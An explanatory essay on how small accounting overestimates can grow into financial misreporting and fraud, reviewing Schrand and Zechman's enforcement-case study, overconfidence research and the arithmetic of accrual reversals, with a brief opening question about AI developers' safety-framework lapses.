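# The slippery slope from small earnings management to fraud, and whether AI developers' safety lapses follow it

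## Earnings management, misreporting and fraud

In accounting research, the slippery slope is an explanation of how some companies come to publish seriously false accounts. It starts when managers overestimate profit slightly, perhaps sincerely. If business then turns out worse than they hoped, they can admit the overestimate and report a bad year, or hide it with a larger, deliberate misstatement. Those who hide it face the same choice a year later, with more to hide. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, read the enforcement files on 49 American companies and judged that about three quarters of them fitted this pattern.

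People now ask whether something similar is happening at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies have repeatedly revised their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. They have also missed deadlines they set themselves. A critic who knows how small earnings management can lead to fraud may see each small lapse as the start of a larger one.

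### Accruals and why they reverse

A furniture maker delivers $100,000 of tables to shops in December, and the shops will pay in the spring. If the maker counted only cash, its earnings would look too low in December and too high in the spring. Accountants avoid this by counting the sale in December, when the company made it. The $100,000 is an accrual, an amount that a company books in its earnings before or after the cash moves.

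Some of the shops will never pay, so at the end of the year the company sets up a reserve for bad debts and subtracts it from that year's profit. Nobody can look up the right figure, so the finance manager estimates it from what customers failed to pay in earlier years, the state of the furniture trade, and perhaps a rumour that one of the bigger shops is in difficulty. Other accruals need similar estimates, such as what a company will spend on warranty repairs that no customer has yet asked for.

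Suppose the shops eventually pay $75,000. The table shows what happens in that case under three possible reserves, excluding manufacturing costs. Its first and last rows use the proportions of an example in *Accrual reversals and cash conversion* (Bloomfield, Gerakos and Kovrijnykh, 2015).

| Reserve for bad debts | Effect on first year's profit | Effect on second year's profit | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
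| None | +$100,000 | −$25,000 | +$75,000 |
| $25,000 | +$75,000 | $0 | +$75,000 |
| $40,000 | +$60,000 | +$15,000 | +$75,000 |

The company gets $75,000 from the sale whatever reserve the manager records. A reserve that is too small moves profit from the second year into the first. The resulting reduction in second-year earnings is called the reversal. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that every accrual either turns into cash or is written off, so the reversal is unavoidable.

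Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) observe in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* that errors in accounting estimates must reverse into later earnings, whether the manager made them opportunistically or by accident. In their example, a company understates its bad-debt expense by $10, and the next year's income is $10 lower as a result.

Short-term accruals usually reverse quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues estimated that they unwound completely within a year at 73 percent of the companies they studied, and within three years at 95 percent. Dechow, Hutton and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Earnings Management*, used these reversals to detect earnings management, and found that including them in tests increased statistical power by around 40 percent. Outsiders cannot always see a reversal, however, because total accruals do not change when a new accrual of the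 same size replaces an old one. A manager can use this to avoid reporting a reversal for a while.

### From honest error to fraud

Suppose the furniture maker now books a reserve of $10,000, when $25,000 will go unpaid, as before. It could have arrived at this wrong figure in quite different ways.

A clerk may have left a page of overdue accounts out of the calculation. This honest error still produces a misstatement, because the reported figure departs from what the accounting rules require.

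Alternatively, the clerk may have made no slip, and the manager may have believed that trade would pick up and the shops would pay. Unlike a slip, which can err in either direction, an optimistic estimate comes from a belief that leans one way, so the manager will tend to err in the same direction next year. Schrand and Zechman call this optimistic bias, an unrealistically favourable belief about an uncertain outcome. Their definition covers both expecting too high a figure and giving too little weight to a bad result. If the belief was reasonable given what the manager knew in December, the estimate may not have broken any rule.

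Suppose instead that the manager privately expects to lose $20,000, knows that the auditor would accept anything between $10,000 and $30,000, and picks $10,000 because profit then matches the forecast. This is earnings management: using discretion over accounting or operations to move reported earnings towards a target. The figure is still within the rules. What has gone is the manager's belief in it. (The manager could get a similar result by cutting the advertising budget in December. Researchers call that real earnings management, and the company pays for it in lost sales.)

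A manager makes an intentional misstatement by going outside the permitted range, such as by booking $10,000 while knowing that two of the biggest customers have gone bankrupt. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Earnings Management*, Patricia Dechow and Douglas Skinner drew the boundary here. Managers on both sides of it intend to distort the picture of earnings, but those who make intentional misstatements also break accounting standards. In practice, people use "earnings management" more loosely. Schrand and Zechman, for example, apply it to intentional misstatements.

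A manager who misreports earnings cannot excuse it by saying the amount was small. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, considered a company whose misstatements together raised net income by 4 percent. Many accountants treated anything under 5 percent as too small to matter. The staff refused to rely on the percentage alone, because a small misstatement can turn a loss into a profit or hide a missed forecast, and small misstatements repeated over several years can add up to a large one. Deliberate misstatements may be unlawful even when they are too small to matter to investors, because companies must also keep reasonably accurate books.

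Fraud in the legal sense also requires an intent to deceive that is provable in court. Intent therefore increases from the clerk's error to the managed estimate to fraud. Rule-breaking doesn't follow the same order, because the clerk's error breaks the rules while the managed estimate stays within them.

Auditors use a simpler division, between fraud and error. In *AS 2401*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of American public companies, treats intent as the main difference between the two and leaves the legal verdict to others. The board also warns auditors that fraud need not involve a grand plan. Managers may tell themselves that a misstatement is temporary and that they will correct it "when operational results improve", which is close to how the slippery slope would look to a manager on it. The board adds that otherwise honest people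 can commit fraud if the pressure is great enough.

### Intent and the enforcement record

The requirement of intent comes from the wording of a 1934 statute, in which Congress forbade any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in breach of the SEC's rules on securities trading. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 rests on that provision. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a Chicago brokerage had lost savings that its president took for escrow accounts that did not exist. They sued the brokerage's auditor, conceding that it had been merely negligent, and argued that a proper audit would have exposed the president's rule that nobody else could open his mail. The Court rejected the claim because it read the statute's wording as covering only intentional conduct. A plaintiff who wants damages must therefore allege scienter, meaning an intent to deceive,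 manipulate or defraud. The Court left open whether recklessness might sometimes be enough.

Four years later, in *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC must also prove intent to deceive under Rule 10b-5. The Court held that under a 1933 statute on the sale of securities, the SEC must prove intent for schemes to defraud, but not for untrue statements or for practices that operate as a deceit on buyers.

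Fraud is hard to establish in a case that began with a sincere estimate. Schrand and Zechman explain that plaintiffs under Rule 10b-5 must offer evidence for a "strong inference" of intent, and that the inference must be cogent and compelling when a court weighs it against other explanations. Honest optimism is one such explanation, at least for the first year.

Researchers who study serious misstatements often start from the Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs) that the SEC has issued since 1982. An AAER is the public record of an SEC accounting enforcement action, which may be a federal lawsuit or an administrative proceeding, against a company, one of its officers or its auditor. A collection that Dechow, Ge, Larson and Sloan described in 2011 had grown to 4,278 releases covering 1,816 cases by the end of 2021, according to its *AAER Dataset Description*. Reserves like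 the furniture maker's also appear in SEC enforcement actions. In a study of five years of its own actions, the SEC counted 126 matters involving revenue and 101 involving expenses, including improper use of reserves, for a total of 227.

An AAER is not a finding of fraud. Schrand and Zechman note that some concern negligence or a disagreement about the accounting, although the SEC alleged intentional acts in the 49 cases they read. AAERs are still a better guide to deliberate conduct than restatements, which are corrected accounts that companies issue. Schrand and Zechman cite an estimate that errors caused 76 percent of restatements between 2002 and 2005. Some evidence also links AAERs to the quality of a company's estimates. Bloomfield and colleagues found AAERs more often at companies whose accruals turned into less cash and at companies whose accruals took longer to unwind. The slower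 unwinding could mean that managers were putting off write-offs.

The record is incomplete because the SEC chooses whom to pursue and which actions to list. The SEC's *Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases Archive 2019* describes its list as a selection. Enforcement also varies from year to year. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*, a review of 2025, reports only 10 new actions in the first year of a new SEC chair, 68 percent fewer than in 2024. A company without an AAER may still have misreported its accounts.

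### Beginnings, causes and predictions

The slippery-slope account contains three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that serious cases often began small. The second is that the small first step helped cause the larger ones. The third is that someone who sees a small lapse today should expect a serious violation later.

The claim that serious cases begin small is the easiest to check, since a researcher can look up the first year in the enforcement files. But those files cover only companies that ended badly, so they can't show how often a small misstatement leads to a serious one. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 companies set their bad-debt reserves somewhat too low in a given year, and that ten of those 500, but none of the others, publish seriously false accounts over the following years. An investigator who read only those ten files would find that every serious case began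 small. Yet 490 of the 500 did nothing worse, so anyone who had forecast a scandal from a low reserve would have been wrong 49 times out of 50, even though the risk in that group was twice the overall rate of one in 100. If all 1,000 companies had set their reserves too low, a low reserve would have been useless for forecasting, because it would not have distinguished the ten from the rest.

Researchers disagree about how common such small overstatements are. Gerakos and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Ray Ball, who condemned the belief that earnings management is "rife". Ball found it odd that academics could detect distortions that auditors, who have much better information, apparently cannot. Gerakos and colleagues do find patterns consistent with earnings management, but they studied companies that earlier researchers already had reason to suspect.

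Small earnings management can predict fraud without causing it. Some executives may be careless with figures, or have bonuses that reward a high profit every year. A lasting trait or incentive of this kind, a stable disposition, would produce low reserves in ordinary years and invented sales in desperate ones. The low reserve would then be a useful warning but not a cause of the later fraud. The two explanations differ on what would have happened if an auditor had made the company raise its reserve at the start. On the causal account, the later misstatement would have been less likely because there would have been no reversal to hide. If a stable disposition was responsible, the executive would have found another occasion to misreport.

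A real cause can also predict little. Among the imaginary companies, reversals may have pushed all ten serious offenders into lying, while the other 490 reported their losses and carried on.

The slippery slope in accounting differs from the slippery-slope argument in political debate, in which a speaker opposes a modest step because a disastrous one will supposedly follow. Critics reasonably ask such a speaker how one step leads to the other. In accounting, the mechanism is specific, and an auditor can look for it in the books. The overstatement reverses and reduces the next year's profit, and the managers must either report the shortfall or conceal it. This doesn't imply that every company that overstates its profit will end up committing fraud. The furniture maker, for example, can admit that it failed to reserve the $15,000 and report a bad year.

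## The honest but optimistic first estimate

A manager who is sincerely optimistic about the shops might set the furniture maker's reserve too low and still be making an honest estimate. The estimate would be dishonest if the manager knew it was too low, however optimistic they were that next year's profit would absorb the difference.

Schrand and Zechman provide the main evidence that serious misreporting often starts with optimism. Their data are more useful for detecting optimism than for telling these two managers apart.

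### Sorting the 49 cases

They started with 50 companies that other researchers had collected for a study of executive pay, each with at least one AAER between January 1996 and November 2003. They dropped Thor Industries, where a subsidiary's controller had managed earnings to hide his own theft from head office. Both then read every release on the remaining 49 companies.

They classed 13 as fraud cases, including Adelphia, Enron, HealthSouth and Tyco. In these, the SEC named personal gain as the main motive, through insider trading or higher pay, and made at least one executive give money back. They classed the other 36 as misreporting cases. In 26 of them, executives mainly wanted to hit a target, such as an internal budget or a Wall Street forecast. In six, executives wanted a higher share price before raising money from investors. In the rest, executives had motives such as influencing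 a merger or hiding losses that would have exposed a bad business decision.

The courts also punished the fraud cases more harshly. At least one executive went to prison in more than 45 percent of the fraud cases, compared with 14 percent of the misreporting cases, and the median prison sentence was 45 months, compared with 21. The accounting methods differed less clearly. Executives invented revenue in 54 percent of the fraud cases and 33 percent of the misreporting cases, and booked revenue too early in 38 percent of the fraud cases and 56 percent of the misreporting cases. With so few cases, chance could explain either gap. Only improper dealings with related parties, such as businesses connected to the executives, differed in frequency by more than chance would readily explain.

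The claim that three quarters of the cases fit the slippery slope depends on this sorting. The three quarters are the 36 of 49 cases in which the SEC did not put personal gain first and took no money back from executives. Schrand and Zechman did not sort the companies by whether the first misstatement was sincere or whether later misstatements grew. A case in which an executive invented sales to meet a forecast and never had to repay anything would count as misreporting. Twelve of the 36 cases involved invented revenue, although the breakdown of methods does not give the year it started.

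### What happened to profits

To look for optimism, the researchers paired each misreporting company with one of similar size in the same industry that had no AAER during the period. They matched 19 of the 36 to a company in the same narrow industry class with total assets within 10 percent, and accepted a looser industry match for the others. They then calculated each misreporting company's unmanaged income, which is its reported income minus the misstated amount.

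The table shows the median changes, with the number of misreporting or fraud companies used to calculate each one in brackets. The number of companies falls quickly because some never published the corrected amounts and many cases ended before a third year.

| Median change | Misreporting companies | Matched companies | Fraud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged income, year before to first year | −38% (24) | −31% | −143% (8) |
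| Unmanaged income, first to second year | −51% (18) | +36% | −4% (6) |
| Unmanaged income, second to third year | −68% (6) | +11% | +13% (3) |
| Misstatement, first to second year | +18% (21) | n/a | +71% (6) |
| Misstatement, second to third year | +26% (9) | n/a | +23% (4) |

A fall of 143 percent means that a profit became a loss. A company that had earned $100 million would have lost $43 million.

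Schrand and Zechman conclude that the 36 misreporting companies had reported more optimistic earnings than the matched companies in the first place, and had not just been unlucky. If all companies had put some hopeful estimates into their accounts, and the 36 were the ones whose business then collapsed, their unmanaged income should have fallen much further than that of the matched companies. In the first year the two groups suffered similar falls, and the later differences were not statistically significant.

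The second-year figures are less favourable to this argument. First-year overestimates usually reverse in the second year, so that is when the executives found out whether they had been right. In that year, the median misreporting company's unmanaged income halved, while the median matched company's recovered by 36 percent. Just over half of the misreporting companies made an underlying loss, compared with 16 percent of the matched companies. With only 18 pairs, chance could fairly easily produce the gap in income growth (p = 0.20), but a test on so few companies also can't establish that the two groups fared alike.

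So bad luck is still a possible explanation, and one that is kinder to the executives. If the matched companies did recover, an executive who expected a recovery was expecting roughly what competitors got, and may have been no more overconfident than their executives were.

### How fast the misstatements grew

Misstatements at the misreporting companies grew by a median of 18 percent in the second year and 26 percent in the third. At those rates, a $10 million misstatement would grow to $11.8 million and then $14.9 million. This is only an illustration, because the two medians come from different numbers of companies. Growth of this size would not turn a trivial misstatement into a disastrous one over those years.

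Schrand and Zechman describe the first misstatement as "relatively small, and possibly unintentional". They report growth rates rather than amounts, so "small" can only mean smaller than what followed. At the median growth rate of 18 percent, the first misstatement was already about 85 percent as large as the second. At about half of the 21 companies, misstatements grew more slowly than that, and some may have shrunk. Part of the increase could also reflect companies getting bigger, since a misstatement that stays at the same share of sales rises in dollars when sales rise.

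Managers at the misreporting companies misstated more as business kept getting worse, as one would expect from people covering up earlier overestimates. Managers at the fraud companies, by contrast, began misstating in a terrible year and carried on even after the decline had levelled off. Schrand and Zechman add that misstatements at the fraud companies did not follow a rising pattern.

That last point is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which the median fraud misstatement grew by 71 percent and then by 23 percent. They also write in the paper's introduction that the fraud companies continued the false reporting "and even increase it". Perhaps they meant only that the growth slowed. But six fraud companies in one year and four in the next are too few to support a contrast, and the two groups' growth rates did not differ significantly. We therefore can't use a growing misstatement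 to identify cases that began with optimism. The difference in underlying profits may be real, but it depends on equally few fraud companies.

### Monitoring, pay and personality

If the misreporting companies did publish more optimistic accounts, the reason may be that their executives were more optimistic than others, or that their boards did less to restrain them. Schrand and Zechman looked for evidence of both.

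Schrand and Zechman had board data for 23 misreporting companies and their matched counterparts, and found little difference between the two groups. About 70 percent of each group had a shareholder who owned more than 5 percent of the company. The chief executive also chaired the board at 83 percent of the misreporting companies and 78 percent of the matched ones, and most companies in both groups had an audit committee. The outside directors of misreporting companies held more seats on other boards, which may have left them less time for each. Schrand and Zechman were reluctant to conclude that monitoring made no difference, because the sample was small and researchers have only crude measures of whether a board would catch a misstatement.

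Schrand and Zechman's best evidence that the executives were overconfident came from how those executives were paid. In economic models of contracts, a mildly overconfident executive expects hard work to succeed, so a company can motivate that person with a smaller bonus. An extremely overconfident executive overvalues rewards for success and prefers a contract with many of them. Schrand and Zechman associate the extreme form with narcissism and expected to find it in the fraud cases.

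Schrand and Zechman had data on 75 executives whom the SEC had accused in the misreporting cases, and matched 70 of them with counterparts at the comparison companies. In the year before the misstatements began, the accused executives had received lower salaries and much lower bonuses than their counterparts. The median bonuses were roughly $25,000 for the accused and $166,000 for their counterparts, converted from the logarithms in the paper. The accused therefore seem to have had less to gain from inflating profit, which makes greed a less convincing explanation. Executives whom the SEC individually accused of enriching themselves had larger bonuses, as the narcissism argument predicted.

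This is an unreliable way to measure overconfidence, since both a low bonus and a high one can count as signs of it. A low bonus can also have more ordinary causes, such as short tenure or a company loss. The accused executives had been at their companies for a median of three years, compared with six for their counterparts. In the year before the misstatements, 26 percent of their companies had lost money, compared with 14 percent of the matched companies.

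The short tenure counted against the theory. Schrand and Zechman had expected people with a long history at a company to be more overconfident, because they would feel more in control of it. Executives in the fraud cases did have longer tenures and more often came from the founding family, but those in the misreporting cases did not. The accused executives did not differ from their counterparts in education, age or sex. Schrand and Zechman call the evidence from these cases mixed.

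Hiring is more persuasive evidence of optimism, because it costs money. In the year before the misstatements, the median misreporting company increased its staff by 28 percent, compared with 11 percent at the matched companies. In the first year of misstatement, the median increase was 8 percent at the misreporting companies and 6 percent at the matched ones, and only 28 percent of the misreporting companies cut staff, compared with 40 percent of the matched ones. A manager who expected a long decline would have had little reason to hire. But most of the difference in hiring comes from the year before the misstatements, and fast-growing companies often need outside money, which gives their managers a reason to make the accounts look better.

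### Two larger samples

Schrand and Zechman then tested overconfidence on companies outside the original 49-case comparison. The first group was 92 software and hardware companies, eight of which had an AAER between 1992 and 2004. They scored each chief executive by how much more he or she earned than the second-highest-paid executive. In one version, they also scored the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, giving four points for a picture alone on at least half a page and one point for no photograph.

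Higher scores were associated with a higher probability of an AAER. Relative pay accounted for most of this association, and the photograph made no significant difference by itself. But eight cases are very few for a statistical model with at least seven explanatory variables. The indicators also came from a study of narcissism in chief executives, the trait that Schrand and Zechman associate with fraud cases. The indicators did not separate fraud from misreporting in this sample, so it is unclear which of the two the score detected.

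The other sample covered all industries from 1989 to 2001. It contained 167 company-years in which an alleged misstatement began and 53,275 from companies without an AAER. Here they measured overconfidence in two ways. The first was whether the chief executive held an unusually large value of stock options that could have been cashed in at a profit. The second counted a company as overconfident if it showed at least two of four signs: heavy investment, many acquisitions, a lot of debt, and the use of convertible debt or preferred stock. They also tried a version that added the absence of dividends as a fifth sign and required three.

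All these measures predicted AAERs. Of the companies about to begin an alleged misstatement, 61 percent showed at least two of the four signs, compared with 47 percent of the others. In the smaller sample with option data, 67 percent had a chief executive who held on to options, compared with 45 percent. After Schrand and Zechman allowed for company size, growth and profitability, the option measure roughly doubled the odds of an AAER, while the four-sign measure raised them by about half. The absolute risk was still low. On their figures, an alleged misstatement began in about four of every 1,000 company-years with at least two signs, compared with just over two of every 1,000 without.

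This is the best statistical support Schrand and Zechman have for overconfidence, but it has weaknesses too. The option measure and the company-behaviour measures had a correlation of only 7 to 8 percent, which is low for two attempts to measure the same trait. Heavy investment and frequent acquisitions can also be signs of a weak board, and they acknowledge they could not separate the two explanations.

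The bonus result also changed direction. In the broad sample, larger bonuses went with a higher risk of an AAER, but the accused executives in the misreporting cases had received smaller bonuses. This sample also mixes fraud with misreporting, which might explain the reversal. The reversal still makes low bonuses harder to accept as a general warning sign.

### Later research on overconfidence

The option measure assumes that a cautious chief executive would cash in profitable options and invest the money elsewhere, because their salary and reputation already depend on the company. Keeping the options therefore suggests a high opinion of the company's future. But it might also reflect a wish to delay tax, a rule imposed by the board, or a correct belief that the shares are undervalued.

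*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) checked a stricter version of this measure against personality assessments. A consulting firm had spent about four hours interviewing each of more than 2,600 candidates for senior management jobs. The researchers identified 67 who later became chief executives of public companies, nine of whom kept very profitable options until the final year before expiry.

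Those nine had scored lower on organisation, analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism, as psychologists would expect of overconfident people. This gives the measure some support, but the nine had also scored lower on general ability, which complicates using the measure as evidence for the slippery slope. A less able chief executive may run into trouble more often, and so have more bad years to hide, without being unusually hopeful about any particular estimate. Kaplan and colleagues found that options captured something beyond low ability in their study of investment decisions, but they did not test misstatements.

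Overconfidence also predicts shareholder lawsuits. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, counted the class actions from 1996 to 2012 that accused companies of misleading their shareholders. About 4.5 percent of companies without an overconfident chief executive faced one in a given year. An overconfident chief executive added about 1.5 percentage points, an increase of roughly a third. Overconfidence among the other senior executives raised the risk further.

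They also have better evidence than Schrand and Zechman on whether monitoring can restrain overconfident executives. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock-exchange rules forced American companies to strengthen their boards and made chief executives sign off on the accounts personally. Before the Act, an overconfident chief executive did not increase the risk of a lawsuit at companies that already met the main requirements. At other companies, overconfidence increased the risk substantially, but the effect shrank after the Act. Monitoring may therefore have mattered more than a comparison of 23 pairs of companies could show.

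These results make it more credible that overconfidence causes trouble in general, but they are weaker evidence that it causes false accounts. Shareholders can sue over a wildly optimistic sales forecast even if the accounts are correct, and Banerjee and colleagues counted lawsuits whether or not they succeeded. They also did not assume that overconfident executives are honest, and argued that such executives might conceal bad news because they expected good results to make up for it later.

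### What the executives believed

That argument describes the manager who knows the reserve is too low. Schrand and Zechman also allow for this manager, whose first misstatement may have been deliberate but fairly minor, and who expected future profits to cover it. They also allow for a manager who was optimistic only about not getting caught, which has nothing to do with honest estimation.

No one recorded what the executives believed, so Schrand and Zechman inferred it from profits, pay and hiring. Profits are especially ambiguous evidence, because when a low reserve masks a fall in profit, the accounts look the same whether the manager believed the reserve was adequate or wanted to hide a bad year.

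The SEC's allegations favour the less charitable explanation. It alleged intentional acts in these cases, and Schrand and Zechman define the first year as the first year of alleged misstatement. An innocent overestimate may have come earlier, or the SEC may have treated one as deliberate after seeing what followed, but the enforcement files don't establish either possibility. From those files, Schrand and Zechman judged that 73 of 103 accused executives, across both kinds of case, had orchestrated the misstatements, another 23 had taken part, and seven had been reckless in not knowing.

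Schrand described the path more fully when Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's online journal, interviewed her about an early draft of the paper. In her telling, an executive believes the company is having a temporary run of bad luck. He thinks it would be best for employees and shareholders if he covered up the problem for a while, so that nobody mistakes one poor quarter for a sign of the future. He is sincere about the company's prospects, but he knows he is hiding something.

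The two companies in the interview show how much the starting point matters. In 2000, managers at the computer maker Gateway began lending to customers whose credit applications had been rejected. The lending was legal. By 8 June they had made $10 million of these loans, and two days later they were considering a goal of $20 million. When they asked one division head whether he could reach his $975 million revenue target without the extra loans, he said he was already counting on $30 million from them. Not disclosing the loans probably didn't matter much to investors at first, but it became misleading as the programme grew. Gateway's managers may well have started without a plan to deceive.

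Waste Management had to correct its earnings for 1992 to 1997 by $1.7 billion. Here too the early amounts were small, but a small misstatement can be dishonest from the start. The SEC alleged that executives set profit targets and then improperly removed or postponed expenses to meet them.

Some finance executives have since described their first steps toward fraud. In *Boiling the Frog Slowly*, Suh, Sweeney and colleagues (2020) interviewed 13 men who had faced criminal charges over major accounting frauds. One former controller remembered his colleagues' attitude as "We are going to grow our way out of these problems". This resembles the optimism that Schrand and Zechman describe, except that the group already knew it had problems.

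Another former controller, whom the researchers call Ralph, had a more innocent start. His company's new computer system had failed to record sales properly, and the audit partner suggested that the company estimate them. Ralph was shocked, but the company published the estimates. Later the chief financial officer told him to make entries that he knew manipulated the figures. He had a third child on the way and made them because he feared for his job. His account goes from an uncertain estimate to a deliberate misstatement, but fear and obedience play a larger part than overconfidence.

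Others recalled no innocent beginning. A former chief financial officer had weighed the benefit to the company against the risk that auditors would catch him, and knew when he had crossed the line. Another had joined a fraud on his first day. Six of the 13, including Ralph, mainly described going along with what colleagues or superiors wanted.

These accounts rely on memory, and the men had reasons to remember their own conduct favorably. Suh and colleagues found contact details for 104 executives, most of whom declined or never replied. After the first interviewee reacted badly to the word "fraud", the researchers asked the others about "crossing the line" instead. Three of the 13 interviewees still denied doing anything wrong.

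Even so, the interviews complicate any account that treats a company as having one state of mind. A chief executive may sincerely expect a recovery while the controller who books the figures knows they are false. People also change jobs. One interviewee had joined a company where accountants were already under pressure to find extra earnings every quarter, and he said his colleagues "might have crossed the line before I ever walked in the door". If he was right, someone else had made the first estimate, and he could not have known whether that person believed it.

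## Why an overstatement has to grow

An overstatement reverses in the next year's accounts, whatever the person who made the first estimate believed. Managers who want to report the same profit again then need a larger overstatement. This part of the slippery slope is arithmetic, so it would affect even managers whose characters never changed and who never needed moral disengagement, the reasoning by which people excuse acts that conflict with their standards.

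### The arithmetic over four years

Suppose a company truly earns $100 million every year. Stock analysts forecast $105 million for the first year and raise their forecast by $5 million each year after that. The managers always report what the analysts forecast, and every overstatement reverses in full a year later. The table shows the result in millions of dollars.

| Year | True earnings | Reversal of last year's overstatement | Target | New overstatement needed |
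|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | −5 | 110 | 15 |
| 3 | 100 | −15 | 115 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | −30 | 120 | 50 |

In the second year, the managers need $10 million of false profit to close the gap between true earnings and the target, and another $5 million to offset the reversal of the first overstatement. By the fourth year, the gap is $20 million and the reversal is $30 million, so they need $50 million, ten times as much as in the first year, although business has been steady and they have made the same decision every year.

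Each year's overstatement equals that year's gap plus the previous year's overstatement, so it is the sum of every gap so far. In the fourth year that is 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 50.

Someone who corrected the accounts afterwards would find smaller errors in each year's profit. In the fourth year, the company reports $120 million but earned $100 million, so its profit is $20 million too high. The balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes, overstates its net assets by the full $50 million.

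This helps explain why the misstatements in Schrand and Zechman's cases grew by a median of only 18 percent and then 26 percent. Schrand and Zechman measured the error in each year's profit. If a company has a gap of $50 million that widens by $10 million a year, its annual error grows from $50 million to $60 million to $70 million, or by 20 percent and then 17 percent. But the overstatement its managers must produce grows from $50 million to $110 million to $180 million.

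Managers need less new overstatement when earlier overstatements reverse more slowly. If half of each overstatement reversed after one year and half after two, the managers in the table would need about $38 million of new overstatement in the fourth year. But the balance sheet would still be $50 million too high, because part of the third year's overstatement would not yet have reversed.

Meanwhile, the longer managers wait to tell the truth, the more it reduces the profit they report. In the first year, they would have missed the forecast by $5 million. If they wait until the fifth year, they have to report a profit of $50 million, right after reporting $120 million, even though the company is still earning $100 million.

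### How the growth can stop

The managers may get out of trouble if business improves. The next table keeps the same targets and changes only the company's true earnings in the third and fourth years.

| True earnings, years 1 to 4 | New overstatement needed, years 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 5, 15, 30, 50 |
| 100, 100, 115, 120 | 5, 15, 15, 15 |
| 100, 100, 120, 130 | 5, 15, 10, 0 |

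In the bottom row, earnings rise above the target and the managers use the surplus to absorb the reversals. By the end of the fourth year the balance sheet is correct, and the company has reported the same smooth $105, $110, $115 and $120 million as before. An executive who expects to grow out of a problem is hoping for this outcome, but it requires a strong recovery. In the middle row, earnings only return to the target, and the managers have to replace the same $15 million every year.

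Managers can also stop by accepting a bad year. In the bad-debt example from Gerakos and colleagues, managers hide a one-year drop in sales by reporting the company's usual profit of $40. Sales recover the next year, but the reversal cuts reported profit to $30, so the managers have only postponed the bad year. After that, reported profit returns to normal.

An overstatement grows only if it reverses, true earnings stay below the target, and the managers prefer overstating again to reporting the shortfall. A rising target or falling results would widen the gap between true earnings and the target. Even a constant gap of $5 million would require overstatements of $5 million, $10 million, $15 million and $20 million in successive periods, because each must cover both the gap and the reversal of the previous overstatement. The overstatement may also help raise the target, because analysts who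 believe a company earned $105 million will probably start their next forecast from that figure.

Managers can try to bring the target down instead. *Consistency in meeting or beating earnings expectations and management earnings forecasts* (Kross, Ro and Suk, 2011) found that companies with a record of meeting forecasts warned of bad news more often than other companies, particularly when analysts were optimistic. But analysts cut their forecasts by less after these warnings, which limits how far a company can lower the target this way.

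Share prices give some idea of what it costs to report a shortfall. *Maintaining a Reputation for Consistently Beating Earnings Expectations and the Slippery Slope* (Chu, Dechow and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 companies that, according to the SEC, had manipulated their annual earnings between 1985 and 2010. Most of them had met or beaten analysts' forecasts in all four quarters of at least one of those years. When these companies then missed a forecast, their shares fell by an average of 7.1 percent in three days, compared with 3.7 percent for other companies that missed after an equally good year. The difference was barely statistically significant. The manipulating companies' shares had gained about 5 percent in total around the four good quarters' earnings announcements, so one miss more than erased the gain.

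### Running out of room on the balance sheet

False profit has to appear somewhere on the balance sheet. When the furniture maker sets its bad-debt reserve too low, its balance sheet includes money owed by shops that will never pay. Suppose a larger company has annual sales of $300 million and customers who owe it $60 million. If sales are the same four years later but customers apparently owe $110 million, its auditor will want to know why so much more is unpaid.

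Barton and Simko (2002), in *The balance sheet as an earnings management constraint*, argued that a company that has already overstated its assets has less room to overstate its earnings again. They tested this on 3,649 companies between 1993 and 1999. *Bloated balance sheet, earnings management, and forecast guidance*, by Ho, Liu and Ouyang, describes their measure as a company's net operating assets at the start of the period, relative to its sales. Net operating assets are the things a company uses in its business, such as stock, factories and customers' unpaid bills, minus operating debts such as money it owes to suppliers.

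The higher this ratio was, the less likely a company was to beat forecasts by a wide margin or to miss them only narrowly. We would expect this if past overstatements had left less room for new ones. However, the ratio is a rough measure because it also rises when goods pile up unsold, and a company in that position may miss its forecast because of weak demand alone.

Ettredge, Scholz and colleagues (2010), in *How Do Restatements Begin?*, looked for the same build-up in the years before companies first broke the accounting rules. They measured "balance sheet bloat", meaning unusually high balances of working capital such as stock and unpaid bills. Bloat increased systematically at companies that went on to publish clearly fraudulent accounts. Companies whose later corrections seemed to involve only errors also had more bloat than a control group for two years beforehand, but less than the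 fraudulent companies. The researchers concluded that earnings management explained some of these apparent errors but was not pervasive.

This is good evidence that many frauds follow a period of smaller overstatements, because it covers the years before the first false report. It fits less well with Schrand and Zechman's view that the slippery slope describes their misreporting cases and not their fraud cases, because Ettredge and colleagues found the larger build-up before fraud. The two studies' groups aren't equivalent, though, since Schrand and Zechman sorted their cases by motive.

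### Moving from one method to another

Managers who can't stretch their accruals any further may turn to other ways of managing earnings. Badertscher's *Overvaluation and the Choice of Alternative Earnings Management Mechanisms* (2011) studied companies whose share prices were higher than their businesses justified. Managers at these companies used accruals at first and later moved to real earnings management, such as cutting useful spending. The longer a company stayed overvalued, the greater its total earnings management, and the more likely its managers were to break accounting rules.

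Managers have a good reason to use the methods in this order. In the example from Gerakos and colleagues, the company earns $190 over five years whether or not its managers understate bad debts. If they cut $10 from advertising instead, the company loses $15 of sales the next year, so the five-year total falls to $185. Breaking the rules may save that $5, but it exposes managers to prosecution.

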